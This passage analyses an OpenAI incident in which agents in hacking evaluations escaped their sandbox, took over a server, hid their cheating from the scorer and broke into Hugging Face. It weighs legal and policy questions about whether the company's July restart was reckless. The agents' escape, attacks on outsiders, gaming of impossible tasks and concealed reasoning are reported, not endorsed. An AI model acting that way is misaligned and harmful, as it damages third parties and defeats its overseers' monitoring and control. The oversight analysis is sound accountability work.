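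A halt limited to evaluations would therefore have left agents in training on the same server, learning from the same faulty tasks. Ending the use of IM1 would not have stopped every agent involved either. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some of the agents that got into OpenAI's secrets on July 19 were running on another unreleased model. In Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called securing test environments alone a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will search just as hard for holes if they have the same motivations.

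Cotra is probably right about the long run, and OpenAI's list of holes in its October sandboxes supports her. But the circumstances of the July tests also mattered, since the same models attacked infrastructure far less often when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its products. Stopping the most provocative evaluation would have given OpenAI time to work on the training, and no halt could have done much more.

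### Did any rule require a halt?

Under its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must "halt further development" when a model reaches the level the company calls Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. That level depends on what a model can do, not on how it has behaved. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

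By July 5, OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown flaw in one package server. That was a warning, but it fell far short of doing the same to many critical systems. After the break-in, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. They based this judgment on the attack itself, which nobody could have used as evidence on July 7.

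The framework is hard to apply to this case because stopping ExploitGym would have delayed the measurement that helps decide whether the framework calls for a halt. That is a fair argument for running such tests, but it doesn't explain why they had to run on that server in that week.

The framework also sets rules for a lower level, High, which covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A High model needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". It is debatable whether IM1's use met that condition, because only a few people used the model but they ran large numbers of agents with it. OpenAI's technical report gives no capability level for IM1.

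In the framework's most relevant passage, OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. Another passage gives "trying to escape a container" as an example of evidence that a model isn't following instructions. Agents had succeeded in escaping by late May, and by July 5 OpenAI knew they had taken over a server. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a strong reason to review its safeguards before restarting. It didn't require a longer halt, but a review might have led to one. OpenAI's accounts of early July mention repairs to the server but no such review.

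A responder also could not have learned from the framework who could stop a run. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone they name makes final decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board of directors can reverse them. That process is meant for deciding whether to release a model and is too slow for an alarm at night. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. On August 7, after the incident, OpenAI had decided that a coming model called Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and evaluation was running under stricter controls while much of the rest stayed paused, so even the explicit instruction to halt had not stopped everything.

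On May 28, two days after agents first got out through Artifactory, OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under these rules, response teams investigate safety incidents and take action to contain them "if necessary", which leaves any halt to their judgment. The framework also states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models have limited ways to send anything out, though whoever wrote that line may not have known about the agents' escape.

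The California law is SB 53, which took effect before the incident and requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. These duties mostly involve giving information to the state and the public, and none requires developers to stop testing when agents misbehave.

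OpenAI probably did not even have to report the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the four kinds of incident that the law covers. Three require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophe would be the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, before METR described how agents had tried to fool the evaluation's scorer. METR's account strengthens the case for deception but does not make the condition about catastrophe easier to meet. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

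By late August, OpenAI itself had asked California for a stronger law that would make developers monitor new models while training and evaluating them, according to Fortune (2026). Constantin points out that European law also had a gap, because the relevant duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with IM1.

A California Assembly committee noted that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, and that a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would not. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and it never became law. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered this incident. The bill might have pushed OpenAI to keep a better record of where its models were running, which would have helped in late July. But OpenAI already had the evaluations paused on July 7, and the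 shutdown requirement would not have specified how long to wait before resuming them.

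## How have OpenAI and Congress followed up the charge?

OpenAI's public answer to Hawley's charge is a short statement that doesn't mention the decision to keep testing. Hawley asked for written answers by October 1, but none appear to have become public by early December 2026. On September 30 he held a Senate hearing, which Altman declined to attend. A nonprofit sued OpenAI on September 29, claiming that the company had known its agents were out of control.

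### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko that the break-in was "an important moment for AI safety" and a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI "across the industry". The spokesperson also pointed to the company's published report.

None of this addresses the decision to continue testing. The spokesperson didn't defend the July restart or dispute Hawley's description of it. Calling the incident a warning for the whole industry also shifts attention from what OpenAI did that week. Still, OpenAI faces a Senate investigation and several state inquiries, so it has good legal reasons to tell reporters very little, and its silence isn't an admission.

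The spokesperson's advice to read the report doesn't help OpenAI much, because Hawley based his charge on that report. Readers also won't learn from it who approved the restart or why.

OpenAI could have given a better reply by saying that it had paused and made repairs before restarting. It hasn't publicly offered Hawley this defense, perhaps because doing so would invite questions about who believed the problem was fixed and on what evidence.

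### What happened to the October 1 deadline?

There is no public sign of answers to Hawley's 16 questions or of the internal documents he requested. He also doesn't appear to have announced an extension, a subpoena or a second letter. OpenAI may well have answered privately, since senators don't have to publish what companies send them.

The best guide to what OpenAI might have sent is its reply to Representative Greg Casar, who wrote to the company in August with other House Democrats to ask for the agents' logs. Their letter, which Casar's office published, also urged Congress to hold hearings and investigate OpenAI's "culpability". OpenAI replied on August 31, and two days later Casar wrote back that the reply was "insufficient". OpenAI hadn't included the logs and had referred him to public material, including the Black Hat talk, its own blog post and the METR and Redwood investigation.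 Casar did think the reply revealed "significant security errors", including improper sandboxing.

If OpenAI treated Hawley the same way, it sent him documents that he had already read and considered inadequate. His request is also harder to satisfy with published material than Casar's. The logs Casar wants would mostly show what the agents did, and METR has already worked that out for the week of the attack. Hawley asked for internal communications and the leaders' reasoning, and OpenAI has published almost nothing of either.

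Senator Blumenthal's letter addresses Hawley's charge more directly than Casar's letters do. According to TechSpot, Blumenthal asked about previous containment failures. A full answer would have to cover at least the internet access that a team saw in late May and the June 27 security alert, and it might reveal other failures. It is unclear whether OpenAI met his September 24 deadline.

Blumenthal also raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model that OpenAI had launched on September 3. OpenAI disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its thinking. OpenAI's main promise after the break-in was to have automated monitors read its models' reasoning, but these monitors will be less effective if the reasoning becomes harder to read.

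A subpoena would legally oblige OpenAI to hand over documents, but neither senator is known to have used one. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company after a series of incidents with its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Investigators in California may therefore learn who approved the July restart before anyone in the Senate does, though state investigations often stay confidential for a long time.

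### The September 30 hearing

Hawley chaired the hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", in his disaster management subcommittee. He said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), which gives no reason for the refusal. The hearing came a day before OpenAI's deadline, so Hawley probably had no new documents to ask about.

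Liu names five witnesses:

| Witness | What they told the senators |
|---|---|
| Chris Painter, president of METR | The agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that effort |
| Paul Ohm, law professor at Georgetown University | Existing law might make OpenAI liable, but Congress should pass clearer laws |
| Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models | Developers need independent evaluations and stronger monitoring, including while they train and test models |
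| Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project and a former OpenAI researcher | Companies could put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less direct human supervision |
| Kurt Gaudette, senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company | AI makes attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, and many small utilities can't monitor their networks well |

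Press accounts of the hearing don't quote any of the witnesses on OpenAI's decision to keep testing, though they may have covered it in written testimony. They weren't well placed to discuss it, because Painter's organization had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident and Kokotajlo no longer works at OpenAI. Of the people known to have been invited, only Altman could have explained the restart, or at least said who could.

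Hobbhahn came closest to the subject when he recommended monitoring agents' reasoning in the same setting as the July evaluations. OpenAI was not monitoring it in those evaluations. But he also gave senators a reason not to rely on such monitoring. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people can't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in a form they couldn't fully understand, and that they have no reliable technical fix.

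If later models are harder to read than the July agents were, staff will have to rely more on cruder signs of trouble, such as the network scan and the overloaded server that OpenAI dealt with before the break-in.

#### Who should pay?

Hawley spent much of the hearing on liability. He summarized the rule he wanted as "If you break it, you pay for it." Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards.

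Taken literally, Hawley's rule would make his charge of recklessness unnecessary. A company would owe the same amount for damage its agents caused whether it had been careful or reckless, so nobody would have to prove what its staff knew in May. That would be simpler for victims. It would also give companies a reason to stop a suspicious test early, since they would have to pay for any damage if they let it continue.

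Ohm made a narrower suggestion, urging lawmakers to consider strict liability, which applies even if nobody was at fault, when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and a site that hosts AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.

For harm outside those categories, Ohm pointed to existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair or deceptive business practices. A negligence claim would depend on what OpenAI should have done with the warnings it had, which is also Hawley's question. A product defect claim would be awkward because OpenAI never released the model that drove most of the attack. Ohm also noted that criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent, which is difficult to establish when an autonomous system carries out the act. He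 predicted "a lot of confusing case law" unless Congress acts.

#### Would a pause help China?

Some senators worried that stricter rules would let China get ahead. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy.

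Ernst and Peters were talking about slowing AI development across the country. Hawley's charge concerns a much smaller step, holding back a set of hacking tests for a week or two in July, which would hardly have changed the competition with China. That competition may be a good argument against a national pause, but it does little to excuse restarting the tests.

### The lawsuit over the break-in

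Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action.

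LASST alleges that OpenAI knew more than Hawley claimed it did. It accuses the company of failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it "knew were running amok without proper safeguards", according to the summary of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Hawley had written that OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what the agents were doing.

LASST doesn't seem to have new evidence for the stronger claim. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation. The dates LASST relies on, from the agents' first internet access in May to the restart on July 7, were already known, and they don't show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

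#### Whose knowledge counts?

That gap could matter in court. LASST claims that OpenAI broke a California computer crime law that forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer system or cause someone else to. If "knowingly" means that OpenAI's staff had to know their agents were getting into Hugging Face, LASST's claim would be harder to prove.

LASST may try to solve this problem by treating what the agents knew as what OpenAI knew. In its complaint, LASST cites reasoning in which agents recognized that they were acting unethically and outside their task, and it argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". It also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 1. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

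AB 316 removes an obvious defense, but LASST would still have to prove the rest of its case. A court might refuse to treat a model's written reasoning as its developer's knowledge. If it did accept that idea, LASST could win without showing that any employee had ignored a warning. The outcome therefore wouldn't necessarily show whether Hawley is right.

The case could also end before a court considers any of this. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it has to show that it was itself injured. It argues that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. OpenAI will probably argue that this isn't enough. AB 316 could be a problem for LASST too, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's.

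LASST also lists incidents that came to light after July. According to Constantin, they include a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and attacks on Australian government websites. LASST uses them to argue that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again. The RubyGems attack could also matter to Hawley's charge. It came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so if anyone at OpenAI noticed it at the time, the company had another early warning. Published accounts of the lawsuit don't report that anyone did.

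#### What LASST wants, and where the case stands

LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It isn't seeking damages. The order would not specify when OpenAI must stop a test, but OpenAI could face penalties for contempt if another break-in violated it.

On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports. The request is part of a lawsuit the state brought in June.

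OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri acknowledged that the Hugging Face break-in was "a serious incident" and said the company had taken a series of actions in response, but called LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit". Neither his response nor the statement about Hawley's letter covers what OpenAI knew before the break-in.

The case appears still pending, with no ruling reported by early December. If it survives OpenAI's early attempts to have it dismissed, LASST could demand internal documents and question employees under oath to find out who approved the July 7 restart and what those people had heard about the agents. Getting that far could take many months.

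## Is "reckless" the right word?

On the public evidence, "negligent" fits OpenAI's decisions better than "reckless". Recklessness would mean that the people who let the agents run understood the danger at the time, and the July 7 restart comes closest to that. OpenAI has published very little about what those people were thinking, so one internal document could change the answer.

Hawley used the word in a political letter, so he didn't have to meet a legal test. Reportedly, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI was reckless. The legal definitions still help because they are more exact than everyday usage.

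### What makes conduct reckless?

One standard definition comes from the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US states' criminal laws. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person "should be aware" of such a risk but isn't. Both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have acted, so an ordinary mistake doesn't count as either.

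Tort law, which covers when people must pay for harm they cause, is less settled. Rapp's *The Wreckage of Recklessness* says that the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of that law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial risk of serious harm. Rapp adds that courts have interpreted the key parts of this definition inconsistently.

Under the Third Restatement's broader test, a person can be reckless without recognizing the risk if they knew facts that would make it obvious to someone in their position. The precaution they skipped must also have been so easy, compared with the risk, that skipping it shows indifference. The test covers physical harm, so it applies to a computer break-in only by analogy.

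If the person who approved the July restart honestly believed that the repair had made the agents safe, they were at most negligent under the Code, however foolish the belief. They might still have been reckless under the Third Restatement.

Either word would apply if OpenAI saw that agents might escape the sandbox again and get into systems they had no right to use, even if it didn't predict an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had considered at least part of that risk before the incident. Its technical report lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the dangers its controls were meant to address.

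### Can a company know what no single employee knows?

Constantin writes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were getting onto the internet, although the only people known to have seen it then belonged to one team. OpenAI's technical report uses similar shorthand when it mentions "early signals like those OpenAI saw in this incident". This is harmless in conversation, but Hawley's charge requires more precision. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a corporation can count as a person who acts recklessly, and the hardest part of the charge is deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's.

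American courts have disagreed about whether a company knows everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash with several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction, reasoning that companies divide work into small parts and shouldn't escape responsibility just because no employee saw the whole.

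Another federal appeals court was more cautious in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money. The law there covered "reckless disregard" of the truth as well as actual knowledge. The judges threw out the verdict on false claims because jurors had been allowed to combine innocent pieces of knowledge from employees who might never have spoken to each other.

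Collectively, OpenAI's employees appear to have known a great deal by July 5. One team had seen an agent on the message board and on the internet. Responders had traced network probing to ExploitGym, and other staff had found that agents controlled Artifactory. According to the New York Times, executives had also received complaints about poor monitoring. But no single person is publicly known to have had all this information, or even most of it. Hawley's claim that OpenAI "knew" is therefore much stronger under the 1987 decision than under the 2010 one.

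Even the 1987 decision doesn't fully support the word "reckless". The appeals judges considered the bank's intent separately from its knowledge, and pointed to its employees' flagrant indifference to the reporting rules. Combining employees' knowledge can show that a company had a warning, but not that anyone weighed the danger and went ahead. Evidence of indifference would better support the word. The best evidence of indifference at OpenAI is that nobody is known to have found out what the agents were doing before restarting the tests.

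### The case for the charge

Staff had seen trouble twice before July, and the second time they advised that the run didn't have to stop. Then OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had administrator control of a server. Each of these events could have an innocent explanation, but it's unlikely that they all do.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has followed the incident closely, considers the failure to escalate the warnings OpenAI's worst mistake. He thinks developers should never dismiss it when agents message each other or go online without permission. He suspects that staff focused on how little damage the agents had done and missed what the behavior showed about the system. He also faults OpenAI for restarting without asking how so many agents had learned the same trick.

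His explanation is plausible, but it points toward negligence, because people who misread a warning haven't consciously disregarded it. Mowshowitz also assumes that responders recognized the message board on June 27, which OpenAI's account leaves unclear. Jake Williams, quoted by IANS, also called the lack of new monitoring in July negligence.

#### Were the impossible tasks a known danger?

The agents had a strong reason to cheat if their tasks couldn't be done properly, and OpenAI had been told in print that this might be true of some ExploitGym tasks. Each task asks an agent to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack, but some flaws can crash a program without letting anyone take it over. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) said that some failures might come from "non-exploitable vulnerabilities, where success is impossible".

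The paper's academic authors designed the benchmark, while the companies gave feedback and access to models and helped run some experiments. Two of the authors worked at OpenAI, so at least two people there had presumably read the warning weeks before the restart. It is not known whether they were involved in the July tests or told the people who were.

Wang and colleagues also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. More rarely, an agent that reached the same conclusion looked for entirely new ways to attack. In 210 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the secret "flag" that proves an attack succeeded, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one assigned.

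Those agents were still attacking the practice software, which falls far short of breaking into another company. But the July tests gave agents much more opportunity to go further. Wang and colleagues stopped most runs after two hours, whereas OpenAI let many of its agents work for days. OpenAI had also trained IM1 to be "highly persistent", so the model was less likely to give up when a task seemed impossible.

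OpenAI says in its blog post that it found the 198 unsolved tasks "during our investigation", so there is no evidence that anyone had counted them by July 7, even though the scores already existed.

The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* cites an email sent after the attack, in which the ExploitGym team estimated that 60% to 70% of the tasks were solvable with the usual software defenses turned off. That leaves roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks. OpenAI's models may have "solved" some of these by using the wrong flaw, since OpenAI's scoring didn't check which flaw an agent had used. On the other hand, a task that no model has solved may just be very hard.

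OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The company had deliberately trained its models to be persistent, and the possibility of impossible tasks had already been described in print. The messages were harder to expect without knowing what had happened in May. Mowshowitz argues that the combination wasn't a coincidence, because a persistent model with an impossible task has a reason to look for help.

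This makes the attack more foreseeable than OpenAI suggests. It doesn't show that anybody foresaw it.

### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's best defense is that its staff saw only fragments of the agents' behavior and fixed the flaw they knew about. The company says it had tested the sandbox before the incident. After the restart, the agents got online through a separate flaw in Artifactory that was previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have patched it beforehand.

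However, the flaw that agents used to become administrators on June 26 was also new. OpenAI reported it to the server's maker on July 6, so before the restart it had good evidence that its agents could discover unknown flaws in that server. It had little reason to expect that blocking one flaw would keep the agents from finding another.

OpenAI also calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. That is a fair point in its favor, particularly for the June responders, who had no earlier disaster to learn from. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, but doesn't say whether those cases came first.

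But AI systems had cheated before. OpenAI points to its own work from a decade ago, in which a game-playing agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Staff could have foreseen that one agent might try to get out again, even if they didn't imagine hundreds cooperating.

#### Does the safety purpose excuse the risk?

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to run these tests. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it was trying to "quantify" the models' hacking abilities. Developers need to know what a model can do before they can decide how to protect against it. Under the Model Penal Code, the purpose of an action helps determine whether a risk was justified.

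Turning down the safeguards was also normal for this kind of test. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's usual filters on, the filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools, and the rest made no progress toward an attack. The researchers disabled such safeguards for their main experiments, including those on Anthropic's models. It would be unfair to call OpenAI reckless just for following this practice.

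But the purpose of the tests was also a reason for stronger containment, because a developer that doesn't know how well a model can hack can't safely assume that a sandbox will hold it. And OpenAI never intended to release IM1, so the need to prepare safeguards for customers was a weak reason to hurry that model's tests.

OpenAI still described the test environment as "highly isolated" on July 21, more than two weeks after it learned that agents had taken over Artifactory. If the people who approved the restart believed this too, they probably weren't conscious of the danger, which counts against recklessness. But that would have been an odd thing to believe by then, and a public statement is weak evidence of what staff privately thought.

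#### How much does hindsight explain?

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict. Anyone reading OpenAI's chronology today knows that the strange notes in May led to a break-in in July, but the team didn't know that in May.

That excuses missing the significance of the message board, but not ignoring unauthorized internet access or a server takeover, which were already signs of failed containment when staff saw them.

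OpenAI has conceded less than recklessness. In its technical report, OpenAI says only that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The "should have" in its blog post is close to how the Model Penal Code describes negligence, but OpenAI does not admit in either document that someone recognized the danger and went ahead anyway.

### Testing the arguments at each decision

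Both sides have strong arguments for some of the dates and weak ones for others. Calling what happened in late May a "decision" may overstate it, since OpenAI doesn't say that anyone made one.

| Argument | Late May | June 27 | July 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff had already seen trouble | Weak. This is the first known sighting | Depends on whether responders had heard about May | Strong. Staff had just found the server takeover |
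| Someone chose to go on | Unknown | Strong. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Strong. Someone approved the restart |
| Persistent agents had impossible tasks | Moderate. Some training tasks were impossible by accident | Moderate. The ExploitGym warning was in print | Strong. Agents had also shown that they could take over a server |
| Staff saw only fragments | Strong | Depends on whether they recognized the message board | Moderate. They had a larger fragment and time to investigate |
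| OpenAI had fixed the known flaw | Does not apply | Does not apply | Moderate. The fix worked, but agents could find new flaws |
| Nobody had seen such an attack | Strong | Strong | Weaker. Another escape was easier to foresee |
| The tests served safety | Weak. This was probably a training run | Moderate | Moderate. It doesn't explain the hurry |

#### Late May

The public evidence from May fits negligence at most. A team saw that an agent had internet access it wasn't supposed to have, and OpenAI has admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. Recklessness would require that someone understood the access put others at risk and let it continue. An agent going online without permission is a containment failure, but it doesn't necessarily mean the agent is about to attack anyone.

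What the team did next is unknown. If it reported the problem promptly and someone lost the report, the team itself may have done nothing wrong. If a manager understood that the sandbox was leaking and told the team to carry on, "reckless" would be a reasonable word even for May.

#### June 27

Whether "reckless" is the right word depends on which reading of OpenAI's ambiguous account is correct. If the responders knew only that a hacking test had caused the alarm, they may have made an ordinary mistake, or a negligent one if they barely investigated.

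If the on-call staff also knew that agents were leaving messages on Artifactory and moving through the network, their advice was close to reckless, although they might still have thought the activity was contained inside OpenAI's research network. But one bad judgment by on-call staff wouldn't make OpenAI's leadership reckless. The incident ticket should show what the staff knew.

#### July 7

The restart is the strongest part of Hawley's case, because OpenAI had time to think and knew by then that its agents could take over a server.

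Under the Model Penal Code, the public evidence still fits negligence better than recklessness. OpenAI made real repairs, which is some evidence that staff took the problem seriously and thought they had solved it. If so, they should have seen the remaining risk but probably didn't. Whether their failure was gross enough to meet the Code's definition is debatable, but Williams's word seems fair in its ordinary sense.

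Under the Third Restatement's broader test, Hawley has a good argument. The takeover arguably made the risk of another escape obvious, and OpenAI could have waited for monitoring or started with a small batch of agents. Those precautions look like a small burden compared with the risk of agents attacking outsiders. But responders had mainly found damage inside OpenAI, so the threat to other companies may have been less obvious then than it seems today.

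Whether restarting the tests was reckless depends largely on what the approver knew about the agents' internet access. During the repair, OpenAI restricted the requests that agents could send through Artifactory, which suggests that somebody was worried about where those requests might go. If the approver knew that agents had already been getting online, and the approver still restarted the tests without monitoring, "reckless" would be the right word. The charge would be even stronger if the approver was one of the executives who had reportedly heard complaints about monitoring and chosen speed. If the approver had heard only that a broken server was working again, they may not even have been negligent, and the fault would lie with whoever failed to tell them about the internet access.
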